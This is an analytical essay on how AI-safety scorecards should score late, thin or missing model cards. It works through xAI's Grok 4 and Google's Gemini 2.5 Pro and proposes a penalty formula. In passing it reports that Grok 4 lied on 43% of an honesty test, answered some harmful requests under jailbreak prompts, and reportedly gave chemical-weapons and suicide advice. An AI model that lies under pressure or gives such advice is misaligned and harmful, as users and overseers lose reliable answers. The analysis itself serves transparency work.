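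The strongest criticism came from researchers at rival laboratories. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, Al-Sibai quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who complained that xAI had released no system card and no information about dangerous capability tests. Barak said Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and documented their findings.

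Both men work for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier. Barak also overstated how common cards were. He named Meta and DeepSeek among the companies that publish them, but the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 index had just found model cards and dangerous-capability tests mostly absent at four companies, including those two. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so it had never promised a report on each release.

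Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied on X that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not respond when Nolan asked whether a card existed or would be published (*Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). Hendrycks also did not address Marks's questions about which tests xAI ran, whether it ran them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. If his denial was accurate, though, Marks went too far in saying that xAI did nothing to assess safety.

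### What the August card reported

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the line "Last updated: August 20, 2025" under its title. That wording leaves room for an earlier version, but the file name has the same date, so 42 days is the best estimate of the delay.

xAI concluded that Grok 4 presented a low overall risk of malicious use and loss of control. Its greatest concern was biology, where the model scored well above human experts. The table gives the main results for the API version and shows whether xAI ran each test with its safeguards in place.

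| Test | Result | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Answered 0%, or 1% with a jailbreak in the system prompt | On |
| Harmful tasks for an agent (AgentHarm) | Answered 14% | On |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | Lied on 43% of questions | On |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (VCT) | 60%; human experts 22.1% | Removed |
| Finding errors in biology protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 47%; human experts 38.4% | Removed |
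| Hacking challenges (CyBench) | Solved 43% | Removed |

Because of the biology results, xAI had put filters on all its products to block help with biological weapons, and it added similar filters for chemical weapons. So the answer to Marks's last question, whether the results called for more safeguards, was yes. But xAI doesn't say when it installed the filters, so a reader can't tell whether Grok 4 had them when it was first released to users.

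The same problem affects every result in the table that was measured with safeguards on. xAI describes these as results for the products "now available to our customers", and says that "as of this writing" a system prompt provides additional protection. xAI reports that the model refused far more harmful requests when that prompt included the refusal policy, and lied less when told to be honest. It gives no figures for the model without these instructions. If xAI added them after the launch, Barak's July claim about the advice on chemical weapons and the near-zero answer rate in the August card could both be correct.

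xAI certainly changed some prompts after the launch. It had found that Grok 4, when asked its surname, searched the web and picked up the MechaHitler meme, and that when asked for an opinion it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The company told users that it had adjusted the prompts and posted the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also keeps the prompts for its consumer products there. A rater could search the dated history of those files for the day the refusal instructions first appeared, which would settle more than the card does.

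The tests without safeguards are better evidence about the model as launched, because they measure what the underlying model can do. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey that autumn, xAI said it had released the same model version that went through its final safety tests. If so, the biology and hacking scores apply to the model in July as well as in August. Some doubt remains, because xAI doesn't name a specific version in the card. The consumer version also scored 71% on the virology test, 11 points above the API version, and xAI does not explain the difference.

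xAI gives no dates for any of the tests, and no reason for the delay.

### Snapshot scoring and event scoring

Under snapshot scoring, a rater scores what exists at the evidence cutoff, regardless of when it appeared. Under event scoring, the rater scores each release on what the company had published at the time, so a lapse still counts even if the company publishes a card later. The AI Safety Index is close to a pure snapshot, and Grok 4 is an example of what that method can miss.

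The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the Summer 2025 edition until 24 June. Its panel finished grading on 9 July, the day xAI launched Grok 4, and the scores do not reflect the launch, according to the published report. The Winter edition counted evidence up to 8 November, 80 days after the date on the card. The entire period when Grok 4 had no card therefore fell between the two evidence cutoffs.

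Between those editions, xAI's Risk Assessment grade rose from an F (0 points) to a D (1.18). The Future of Life Institute used the August card to fill in xAI's entries on dangerous capabilities, and named xAI as one of two companies that had shared more about their risk assessments since the previous edition. The institute does not mention the six-week gap in its key findings, its comments on each domain, or the grading sheets for Risk Assessment and Information Sharing. It advises xAI to allow more testing before deployment than the company did for Grok 4, but this advice does not address the date of the card. Panelists had little room to raise the gap under Risk Assessment because the grading scale covers the quality of a company's assessments, outside review and the control of serious harms, but not when the company published.

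The higher grade raised xAI's overall score by about 0.2, to 1.17, which put the company fourth of eight. With another zero in Risk Assessment, xAI would have scored about 0.98, level with Alibaba in last place. The card may not account for the whole gain, because two new experts had joined the panel and the institute had changed some indicators in other domains. But since the previous edition, xAI had released its most capable model without a card, and a reader comparing the two editions would see only progress.

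An event scorer using the same cutoffs would have listed every release between 24 June and 8 November, including Grok 4, and recorded that Grok 4's card came 42 days after launch. The lapse would have counted only in the Winter edition. Counting each release in only one edition also addresses the worry that event scoring punishes a company indefinitely for something it has since fixed.

Event scoring takes more work than snapshot scoring. A snapshot scorer needs one search per company on one day, while an event scorer needs the release date of every model and the publication date of its card, and companies often make the card's date hard to find.

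### Should a late card remove the whole penalty?

The best argument that publishing a card late fully repairs the lapse is that later readers have what they need. Someone choosing a model in September 2025 could look up Grok 4's scores for biology and hacking, and it made little difference to them that xAI had published the card in August instead of July. If a scorecard is meant to tell people which companies' risks they can assess today, it should rate companies on what is available at the time of scoring.

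Full credit also gives a company a reason to publish after it has missed the deadline. If the penalty were permanent, xAI would have gained nothing on the scorecard by disclosing that its model lied on 43% of questions in an honesty test, along with its other results. The Summer 2025 index appeared eight days after the launch and urged xAI to publish its evaluations in upcoming cards. xAI did so about five weeks later. The timing fits the theory that scorecards encourage publication, but xAI has not said what prompted the card. It was also under pressure from the press, and EU obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect that August.

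However, a late card misses the weeks when readers need it most. Grok 4 was xAI's leading model for about four months, until Grok 4.1 arrived in November, and it had no card for roughly the first third of that time. The August card couldn't help anyone who had made a decision in July. It wasn't even a reliable record of what they had been using, since its refusal and honesty results describe the safeguards of late August.

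The more serious objection is that letting a late card fully repair the lapse removes any penalty for delay. Given the cutoffs of 24 June and 8 November, a company could have launched a model on 25 June and published the card 136 days later without losing any credit. A company with embarrassing results would have good reason to wait until reporters had lost interest. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but a rater should not adopt a rule that rewards it.

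These arguments conflict because they concern different decisions by the company. If a card is worth ten points and the rater allows a full cure, the company loses nothing by missing the deadline and gains ten points by publishing afterward. With no cure, it loses ten points by missing the deadline and gains nothing by publishing afterward. If a late card earns five points, the company loses five by missing the deadline and gains five by publishing late. The rater is dividing the same ten points between two incentives, so strengthening one weakens the other.

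Giving partial credit for a late card is therefore the best rule for a scorecard with a single indicator for cards. The rule works better if the credit shrinks as the delay grows, because a flat reduction gives a company that is already late no reason to hurry.

A scorecard with several indicators can avoid much of this trade-off. It can give xAI full credit for its biology tests on an indicator about dangerous capabilities, which measures what the company has tested, and record the delay on a separate indicator about publication. The company then still gains from publishing late, but would score higher if it published on time.

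### Conditions for a partial cure

A late card can fill most of the gap left at launch or very little of it, so a rater should make any credit for it conditional.

The most important condition is that the card describes the model people received at launch. Companies often improve their safeguards in the first weeks, and they should. But if the card covers only the improved version, a company could release a poorly protected model, fix it in response to complaints and then publish just the good results. To earn the credit, a company that has changed the model or its safeguards should say what it changed and when, and ideally give results for both versions. Grok 4's card partly meets this condition, because its capability scores probably apply to the launch model but its refusal and honesty scores may not.

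The card should also give dates for the main safety tests, and those dates should fall before the release. Suppose a company released a model in July and published its card in August. If it ran the tests in June, it withheld results it already had, and the late card discloses them. If it ran the tests in August, the card is still useful, but it can't show why the company thought the model was fit to release in July. If the card gives no test dates, the rater should conclude only that it doesn't fully repair the lapse.

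For Grok 4, the evidence of earlier testing comes from outside the card. It consists of Hendrycks's denial and two statements by xAI. In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, xAI said that outside testers, whom it did not name, had finished their work before the company put the model into broad internal use, and that at least one had access for more than five weeks. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) later described Grok 4.1's pre-deployment testing as "largely similar" to the testing in the Grok 4 card. These statements make it likely that xAI ran some safety tests before 9 July, but they all come from the company or its adviser, and none gives a date for a particular result in the August card.

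An explanation for the delay deserves the least weight, because any company can write one. It deserves some weight if outsiders can check it, for example if a named testing organisation confirms that its tests finished late, and more if the company gives it before the deadline passes. xAI gave no explanation to Nolan in July or in the card.

On these conditions, Grok 4's card should recover some of the lost points, but fewer than a card that met all three. Assessing the explanation requires the kind of judgment call that a simple rule avoids, which is a reason to keep its share of the credit small. The other two conditions are fairly easy to check, since a rater only has to see whether the company identifies the version it tested and gives the dates. A company that wants the credit can add both in a few lines.

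### Whether xAI's later cards came sooner

People who think a later card repairs the lapse would expect a company that has started publishing cards to publish the next ones sooner. Nolan reported that xAI's earlier versions of Grok had also come out without published safety tests. The table compares the dates on xAI's later cards with what is known about each release.

| Model | Date on the card | Release | Delay |
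|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 9 July 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | After 8 November 2025 | 8 days at most |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | On Google Cloud from 14 April; first public access unclear | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 6 to 9 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | First public access unclear | Unknown |

In its Grok 4.1 card, dated 17 November, xAI describes the model as already available in its web and mobile apps, so the release came no later than that day. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 8 November and lists the release among events that this evidence does not reflect, so the release came after 8 November. If xAI published the card on the date it bears, the delay was between zero and eight days, and the card missed a seven-day grace period by at most one day.

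The content also improved in one respect. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), last updated on 19 September, states that the company evaluated the safety of this cheaper, faster model "prior to release". It gives no test date, but the Grok 4 card from a month earlier included less about when testing took place.

A rater should leave Grok 4.20 unscored until they find the date when the public could first use it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, a week before the release date that Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives for Google's platform. But xAI may have let the public use the model earlier elsewhere, perhaps in an open beta. If it opened one in February, for instance, the card would have been at least five weeks late.

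Grok 4.6 needs the same check, but its card was also corrected after publication. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August and was revised on 17 August. xAI disclosed in the changelog that it had corrected its results on four tests, including a self-harm test and MASK, the honesty test it had also used for Grok 4. Anyone who read the card in its first five days therefore saw wrong figures. An event scorer should still keep the original date, because counting a corrected card as late would give companies a reason to leave their mistakes in place.

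The two later delays that can be estimated, for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.5, are both about a week, so xAI seems to have become much quicker at publishing cards. Lenient scoring may have had little to do with this. California's deadline already applied when xAI released Grok 4.5, and Governor Newsom had signed the law about two months before Grok 4.1 came out. A snapshot scorer would also have missed the change and given xAI no credit for it.

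## Telling a thin card from a missing one

A company can publish a card on release day and still leave out most of what readers need to judge the model's safety. A rater who checks only whether a card exists will give this thin card the same credit as a full one.

Page count is an easy but unreliable test for thin cards. OpenAI's addendum on the October 2025 version of GPT-5 was about three pages, yet it gave test results for what had changed. xAI's Grok 4.5 card had ten pages on the model's abilities before it reached cybersecurity. A minimum length would also encourage padding.

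Section headings are also a poor guide to what a card contains. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, analysed documents for five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They found 947 different section names, and information about a model's use appeared under 97 of them. About 65% of the Hugging Face cards covered safety evaluation, but often superficially. A rater has to read the card and note which safety questions it leaves unanswered.

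### What Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro contained

Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published 22 days after the public got access, had a fair amount of content on some subjects. Google described the model's inputs, outputs and architecture in general terms, listed broad types of training data, and gave scores on 12 capability benchmarks alongside results from five rival models.

The safety results were much sparser. Google reported five automated tests, all as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of Google's content policies fell by 3.6 points for text, 2.1 points across several languages and 4.2 points for images. The tone of the model's refusals improved by 5.7 points, and its ability to follow instructions while remaining safe improved by 12.6 points. Google didn't give the underlying rates, so a fall of 3.6 points could mean that violations dropped from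 4% to 0.4%, or from 40% to 36.4%. For a separate set of tests used in release decisions, Google said only that violation rates were "low".

The most serious omission concerned Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Google listed evaluations under the framework among the tests it had run, but gave no results and didn't say whether the model had reached any of the framework's thresholds. A reader therefore couldn't tell whether Gemini could help someone make a biological weapon. Google also listed red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, again without results. The card had nothing on bias. It named two safety limitations, unnecessary refusals and a tone that could be "preachy".

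Kahn and Nolan reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation "meager" and complained in particular about the missing red-teaming results. "Meager" is a fair description of the safety section, but less so of the pages on capabilities.

Google answered that more would follow in the dangerous-capability reports it had promised and in one technical report per model family. Dividing the material this way can be reasonable, since a company that releases several versions of a model could test the strongest one thoroughly and refer to those results in the other cards. But Bankston worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on.

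A rater can't credit a promised report's content before the report exists. If Google had already published the dangerous-capability results and linked to them from the card, a rater could have treated the two documents as one, but Google had not published them by 16 April. It added details of specific evaluations 12 days later, and a rater should credit them from that date.

### Meta's Llama 4 card

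Meta had also just released Llama 4, with a card that Kahn and Nolan describe as similar to Google's in length and detail. AI safety experts also criticised Meta's card, though its emphasis differed from Google's. Mamirov and colleagues list critical risks, safeguards and fine-tuning among the main subjects of Meta's documentation, along with the model's environmental footprint and quantization (compressing a model so that it needs less computing power).

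Their project's website, AI Transparency Atlas, scores Llama 4 Maverick at 80% for critical risks and 60% for safety evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 45% and 44%. These scores don't compare the two April cards directly, because the project searches all public documents about a model. Google's later reports could have raised Gemini's scores, while Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4. The scores also measure whether a company covered a subject, which is a low bar. They therefore don't show that Meta's critics were wrong.

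Gaps in Meta's card matter more in one respect, because people can download Llama 4 and modify it, and Meta can't recall the copies. *Position: Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that an open-weight model's safety properties do not automatically carry over to modified versions. The checklist it proposes includes how much effort it takes to bypass the model's safeguards. A rater could reasonably expect Meta to report this, but not a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

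### Seven items applied to two cards

The seven public-reporting items in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments are a simple way to measure a card's content. Anthropic earned all seven points for the Claude 3 card and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum, so together these can serve as the example of a full card. The Gemini card appeared after the study's cutoff, so the table applies the same published criteria to it.

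| Item | First Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Claude 3.5 Sonnet documents |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Yes; 12 benchmarks | Yes; benchmark results |
| Limitations specific to the model | Yes, narrowly; unnecessary refusals and tone | Yes; areas for improvement |
| Appropriate uses | Yes; reasoning, coding and long documents, among others | Yes; intended uses |
| Inappropriate uses | No | Yes; unintended uses |
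| Safety evaluations for severe risks | Disputable; framework tests named, but no results | Yes; autonomous replication and cybersecurity |
| Societal risks | No | Yes; discrimination and stereotype bias |
| Results of adversarial testing | No; red teaming named, but no results | Yes; red-teaming results |
| Total | 3 or 4 | 7 |

Whether Google earns the point on the disputable item depends on how much a company has to disclose about its tests. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon the point because it reported testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. By that precedent, Google might earn the point for naming its framework tests. A stricter scorer could object that Google named a policy but not the risks it tested for.

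Google could also have earned the point for inappropriate uses with a separate policy, since Wang and colleagues accepted such policies from Adobe and Stability AI. That would bring its total to five out of seven.

OpenAI also scored five on these items, but the two points it lost were for limitations and appropriate uses. It reported safety evaluations, societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. A company could match OpenAI's total without publishing results on any of those three subjects. So a rater should call a card thin if it has no results for severe risks or adversarial testing, whatever its total.

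Missing results on societal risks should lower a card's score too, but they are too common to define a thin card. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their releases and found that reporting on social impacts was sparse, often superficial, and had declined in areas including bias. In interviews, developers indicated that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless product adoption or regulation depended on them. If a missing bias test alone made a card thin, the label would probably fit too many cards to be useful.

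### Two reasons for a zero

Wang and colleagues give a zero both when they find no relevant document and when the documents they find are insufficient. On adversarial testing, they found nothing from Adobe, while Amazon had described red teaming by people and automated systems but had not published the results. Both companies scored zero. The study's written justifications record the difference, but the scores alone don't show it.

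A company with a thin card can also get the same total score as one that has reported no safety evaluations. On a strict reading, Google's first Gemini card earns three of the seven points, the same as Adobe, which has reported none.

There are good reasons for yes-or-no scoring. Wang and colleagues chose it partly to reduce subjective judgment, though they acknowledge that it can leave out valuable information. It also prevents a company from getting half a point for one sentence saying that it did some red teaming, which gives readers little more information than silence about how the model held up under attack. But a company that includes such a sentence and one that says nothing have different next steps, since Amazon apparently had results it could publish, while Adobe may have had none.

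The opposite error is to give credit for almost any document. Scale AI earned the capabilities point for reporting that its Donovan system could help with military and intelligence planning and target analysis. A scorecard that awarded points just for having a card would give Google's April document and Anthropic's the same score, and a company could earn those points with a page of benchmark scores.

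A rater can avoid both errors by recording whether a card exists separately from what it contains. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) does this for 14 popular image and video generators. One column shows whether a public card exists, and others show whether it reports evaluations concerning children, explicit content and child sexual abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no card. Among the existing cards, only those for OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety. The paper cautions that missing documentation doesn't prove that a company has no safeguards.

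For text models, the rater could mark each of the seven items as absent, mentioned or reported. The items marked absent would determine whether the card is omitted or thin. Only reported items would earn points, but mentioned items would show readers what to ask the company for.

### Weighting the sections that matter most

Equal weights let a company make up for missing safety results with easier items. Mamirov and colleagues try to prevent this by giving safety evaluation 25% of the total score and critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, another 20%. Model details and training data get 15% each, and four smaller sections share the remaining 25%.

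Their scoring is almost entirely automated. A search tool collects public material on each subsection, three language models independently label it "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority decides. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. (The paper counts 23 subsections, but its table lists 36.)

The weights help less than one might expect, because a company that published nothing on safety evaluation or critical risks could still score 55%. Some of the values within the sections are also odd, with a description of the model's architecture worth four points and red-teaming results worth one.

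A bigger problem is that the project's website awards full marks for a subsection if the information is present and zero if it is absent. This seems to discard the distinction between "detailed" and "mentioned", which a rater needs to identify a thin card. Grok 4 scores 100% for safety evaluation, although xAI's card gives no test dates and no refusal or honesty results for the model without its safety instructions.

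Grok 3's score of 100% for critical risks is even harder to explain, given Nolan's report that xAI released its earlier models without published safety tests. The search tool also reads blog posts and other web pages, so it may have found relevant material there. If so, the score reflects what is available online about Grok 3, not what xAI published in a card. The Atlas is an easy way to find likely gaps, but a person should check the documents before a company gains or loses points.

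Completeness is also different from adequacy. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for collecting published test results, makes no judgment about whether a score is good enough for safety or regulatory purposes, which depends on the use and the jurisdiction. A full set of results can still show that a model is dangerous, but publishing those results shouldn't lower a company's openness score.

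### Can a reader judge the tests?

A card can include a result for every risk and still be hard to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard draws on comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover what threat a test concerns, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model's best performance, how well the model performed, what they compared that performance with, and how the company interpreted the result.

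A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and zero otherwise. Half a point requires everything on a stated minimum list, so a passing mention isn't enough. The information must also be in the report itself. If a benchmark's creators published scores for human experts but the company left them out, the company gets no credit. This strict rule spares readers from having to assemble the evidence themselves.

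In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of the standard's developers, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), applied it to some of the most detailed reports of spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and the 27 June version of Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By then Google had published the chemical and biological results missing from its first card, but its report still at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria on any one test. Anthropic's best score was 11 of 23, and OpenAI's scores were 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

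Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat, and left out scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect for the virology test, because the experts had taken a harder version, but it gives a much better idea of the possible risk.

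A small detail about method can matter, as it did in OpenAI's report. On a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader of the report would have seen no progress. On a harder version that the test's creators later recommended, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included example questions, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. If a full card had to satisfy the whole standard, all three would count as thin. The standard is more useful for ranking detailed cards than for separating thin cards from full ones. Its first version also covers only one kind of test for one area of risk.

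Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a related proposal in *Audit Cards*, with more emphasis on the people and conditions behind a test. Under their proposal, each report would identify the testers, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It would also give the testers' reasons, assumptions and limitations. The team scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each of these nine elements, and the average was 0.86. The lowest averages were 0.15 for the selection and payment of testers and 0.35 for access and resources.

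Under this method, a company that admits nobody independently reviewed its tests, and explains why, gets full marks for reporting on review. This is right for an indicator of openness, because a company that loses points for admitting a weakness will learn not to mention it. The lack of review can lower the company's score on a separate indicator of testing quality.

### Do the results support the safety claims?

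In June 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain how they got from test results to the conclusion that a model was safe enough. OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, but the company didn't say why it still believed the model lacked dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro from six multiple-choice tests and some open-ended red teaming, for which it gave no results. Anthropic listed thresholds for many tests on its Claude 4 models but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

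AI Lab Watch accepted that Gemini's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest that the model wasn't dangerous, although Google DeepMind hadn't said what score it would have considered concerning.

The site's second complaint was that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. AI Lab Watch admits it picked its examples selectively, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The first complaint has better support, because Reed and colleagues separately examined the same generation of reports and also found no concrete account of what would have changed the companies' conclusions.

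Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem has eased but persists, though nobody appears to have repeated AI Lab Watch's company-by-company comparison. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with solid evaluations of autonomous research and scheming, and with strong elicitation. It also found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. Without a threshold, a reader can't tell whether a given score should have stopped a release.

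Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) are more critical, arguing in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by two outside bodies. Key sections of the risk assessment were still redacted, and outsiders couldn't rerun the tests behind the safety claims. This is a position paper, not a systematic survey, and it sets a much higher standard than AI Lab Watch, which mainly wanted companies to explain their reasoning.

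*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a narrower audit, examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about whether people can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning. Each of the five indicators appeared in at least one company's disclosures, but no company had reported all five. Each company could therefore fill some of its gaps by following a competitor's example.

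A card should lose points for thinness if the company concludes that its model is safe without saying what result would have changed its mind, which is part of AI Lab Watch's criticism. The company could add that information in a few sentences. A company that describes a weak test fully and honestly should lose points for the test, not for the card.

### A prompt thin card or a late full one?

A full card published six weeks late should score higher than a card like Google's first one that is published on release day and never expanded. A rule that looked only at dates would reverse that order. The thin card would help people who have to choose a model in the first week, but mostly with information about capabilities, which companies usually put in their launch posts anyway. It would do little for anyone worried about severe risks. The full card would miss the first six weeks but would inform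 everyone after that.

The answer changes if the card published on time is short but includes the main safety results. A two-page summary with the company's conclusion on each severe risk, the scores behind it and the thresholds it applied wouldn't be thin under the test proposed above. Published on release day, it would be more useful than a 200-page card in week six.

Companies shouldn't have to choose between publishing a thin card on time and a full card late. If a late full card scores much higher than a thin one, a company whose last tests are unfinished might hold back everything until the card is complete. The rater can avoid this by dating each item separately and giving less credit for those added after release day. Suppose each of the seven items is worth one point if it is on time and half a point if it is late. A company that publishes only three items, all on release day, gets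 3 points, and one that publishes all seven late gets 3.5. A company that publishes three on time and adds the other four later gets 5.

This takes more work because the rater has to compare successive versions of a card. It would also have given Google a reason to publish what it had on 25 March. The card that appeared three weeks later was thin, and Google can't defend that by saying it published quickly.

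### Justified redactions

A card shouldn't be rated as thin because of a narrow redaction, such as one about a biological weapons test. McCaslin and colleagues don't penalise a company for leaving out sensitive details if it states in the report that it shared them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides a statement about them. The company can often publish part of the material. Reed and colleagues suggest printing an example question with the pathogen's name removed, so readers can still see how hard the test is.

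The reliability of an outside statement depends on the body that makes it. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that its own reviewers thought the external reviewers of AI companies were not truly independent. A rater should give more weight to a statement from a government institute than to one from a contractor whose report the company can veto.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for research papers: public evidence, evidence that approved reviewers can inspect in private, and evidence that nobody outside can see. At the third level, a developer may describe its work but may not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. A rater could apply the same principle to cards. A company that withholds its biology results from everyone could get credit for saying it ran the tests, but not for concluding that the risk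 is low.

Unmarked omissions shouldn't get this protection, because readers can't see what is missing. Even independent reports can have this problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a risk report by the evaluator METR, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information. The report didn't need the companies' approval, but METR noted that some supporting context had been removed without a public marker for each omission. A general notice like this is honest, but a rater can't tell from it which findings are affected.

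A redacted result should earn full credit if a credible outside body has seen it and says so publicly. Half credit is reasonable if the company marks the gap and gives a specific reason but hasn't shown the result to anyone. An unmarked gap should earn nothing. Google's first Gemini card would have earned no credit for its missing framework results, because Google didn't say it was withholding them for security reasons.

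## Combining omission, lateness and thinness in one penalty

A scorecard with a single overall score has to compare a full card published six weeks late, a thin card published three weeks late, and no card. The penalty below is an illustration, not any organisation's method. It uses four inputs: whether the company owed a card, how many days late the card was, how much of the required content it included, and whether publishing late can restore credit (a cure).

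### Building the penalty

Scope comes first. If the company didn't owe a card, the release drops out of the calculation and earns neither credit nor penalty. If it did owe one, the release gets this penalty:

Penalty = 1 − (content share × timing credit)

The content share is the fraction of required items that the card includes. The timing credit is 1 for a card published on time and depends on the cure rule for a late one. An omitted card has no content, so its penalty is always 1. If the scorecard allots ten points to cards, a penalty of 0.4 deducts four. The figures below show the credit a company keeps, which is 1 minus the penalty.

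The formula multiplies content by timing because adding them would let one make up for the other. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide to combining measures into one index, warns that when an index adds up its parts, a high score on one offsets a low score on another. If content and timing each earned half the credit, a blank page published on release day would score 0.5, whereas under multiplication it scores zero.

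### Three timing rules

A rater who allows a full cure gives credit to any card that exists at the evidence cutoff. One who allows no cure gives credit only for a card published on release day. A partial cure lies between them, and the simplest version is a straight line:

Timing credit = 1 − (days late ÷ length of the line), but never less than 0

If credit falls linearly to zero over 90 days, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 22-day delay leaves 1 − 22/90, or 0.76, of the credit. The table applies each rule to the three test cases, counting delays from first public access and assuming a cutoff at the end of 2025.

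| Release | Delay | Exists at cutoff | Release day only | 90-day line | 30-day line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4 | 42 days | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Never published | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the 90-day line gives each of the three cases a different score. The cutoff rule gives the same score to delays of three weeks and six weeks, and the release-day rule scores a late card the same as an omitted one. The 30-day line also does this from day 30 onwards, so Grok 4's late card scores no better than GPT-4.1's missing one.

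### Adding the content share

On a strict reading, Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported three of the seven public-reporting items from Wang and colleagues' study, or 0.43. For the arithmetic, we can assume that Grok 4's card reported five, or 0.71, though this is not a finding about the card.

On the 90-day line, Gemini then keeps 0.76 × 0.43 = 0.32 and Grok keeps 0.53 × 0.71 = 0.38. Grok moves into first place, although its card took almost twice as long as Gemini's. GPT-4.1 stays at zero.

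A single scoring decision can change the new order. If the rater credits Google with the disputable item on severe risks, Gemini rises to 0.43 and leads again. The rater could instead date each item separately and credit the severe-risk results from the expanded card, which was published 34 days after launch. Gemini would then score 0.41, which also puts it first. Grok's share is also disputable, because its refusal results may describe safeguards that xAI added after the launch. If the rater removed one item for that reason, Grok would fall to 0.30.

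### Which choices move the result most

The table starts from the 90-day line with content included and changes one choice at a time.

| Choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Full credit if the card exists at the cutoff | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Credit only on release day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30-day line | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini's clock starts at general availability | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0 |
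| One more content item for each late card | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 out of scope | 0.32 | 0.38 | Not scored |

For a late card, the cure rule matters most. Grok 4's credit ranges from 0 to 0.71 depending on that rule alone, while an extra content item adds only 0.08.

Whether GPT-4.1 is in scope matters more to OpenAI's score than any timing or content rule, because an omitted card scores zero under all of them. If OpenAI's launch of o3 the same week earned full credit, the company would average 0.5 with GPT-4.1 in scope and 1.0 without it. Over ten launches, with full credit for the other nine, excluding GPT-4.1 would raise the average only from 0.9 to 1.0.

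The start date matters more as the timing rule gets stricter. Counting from general availability makes Google's card 62 days early, so its timing credit becomes 1 under every rule. With content included, Google gains 0.11 on the 90-day line, 0.31 on the 30-day line and 0.43 under the release-day rule. (By general availability Google had also published the expanded card, so a rater using that date would probably credit at least one more item.)

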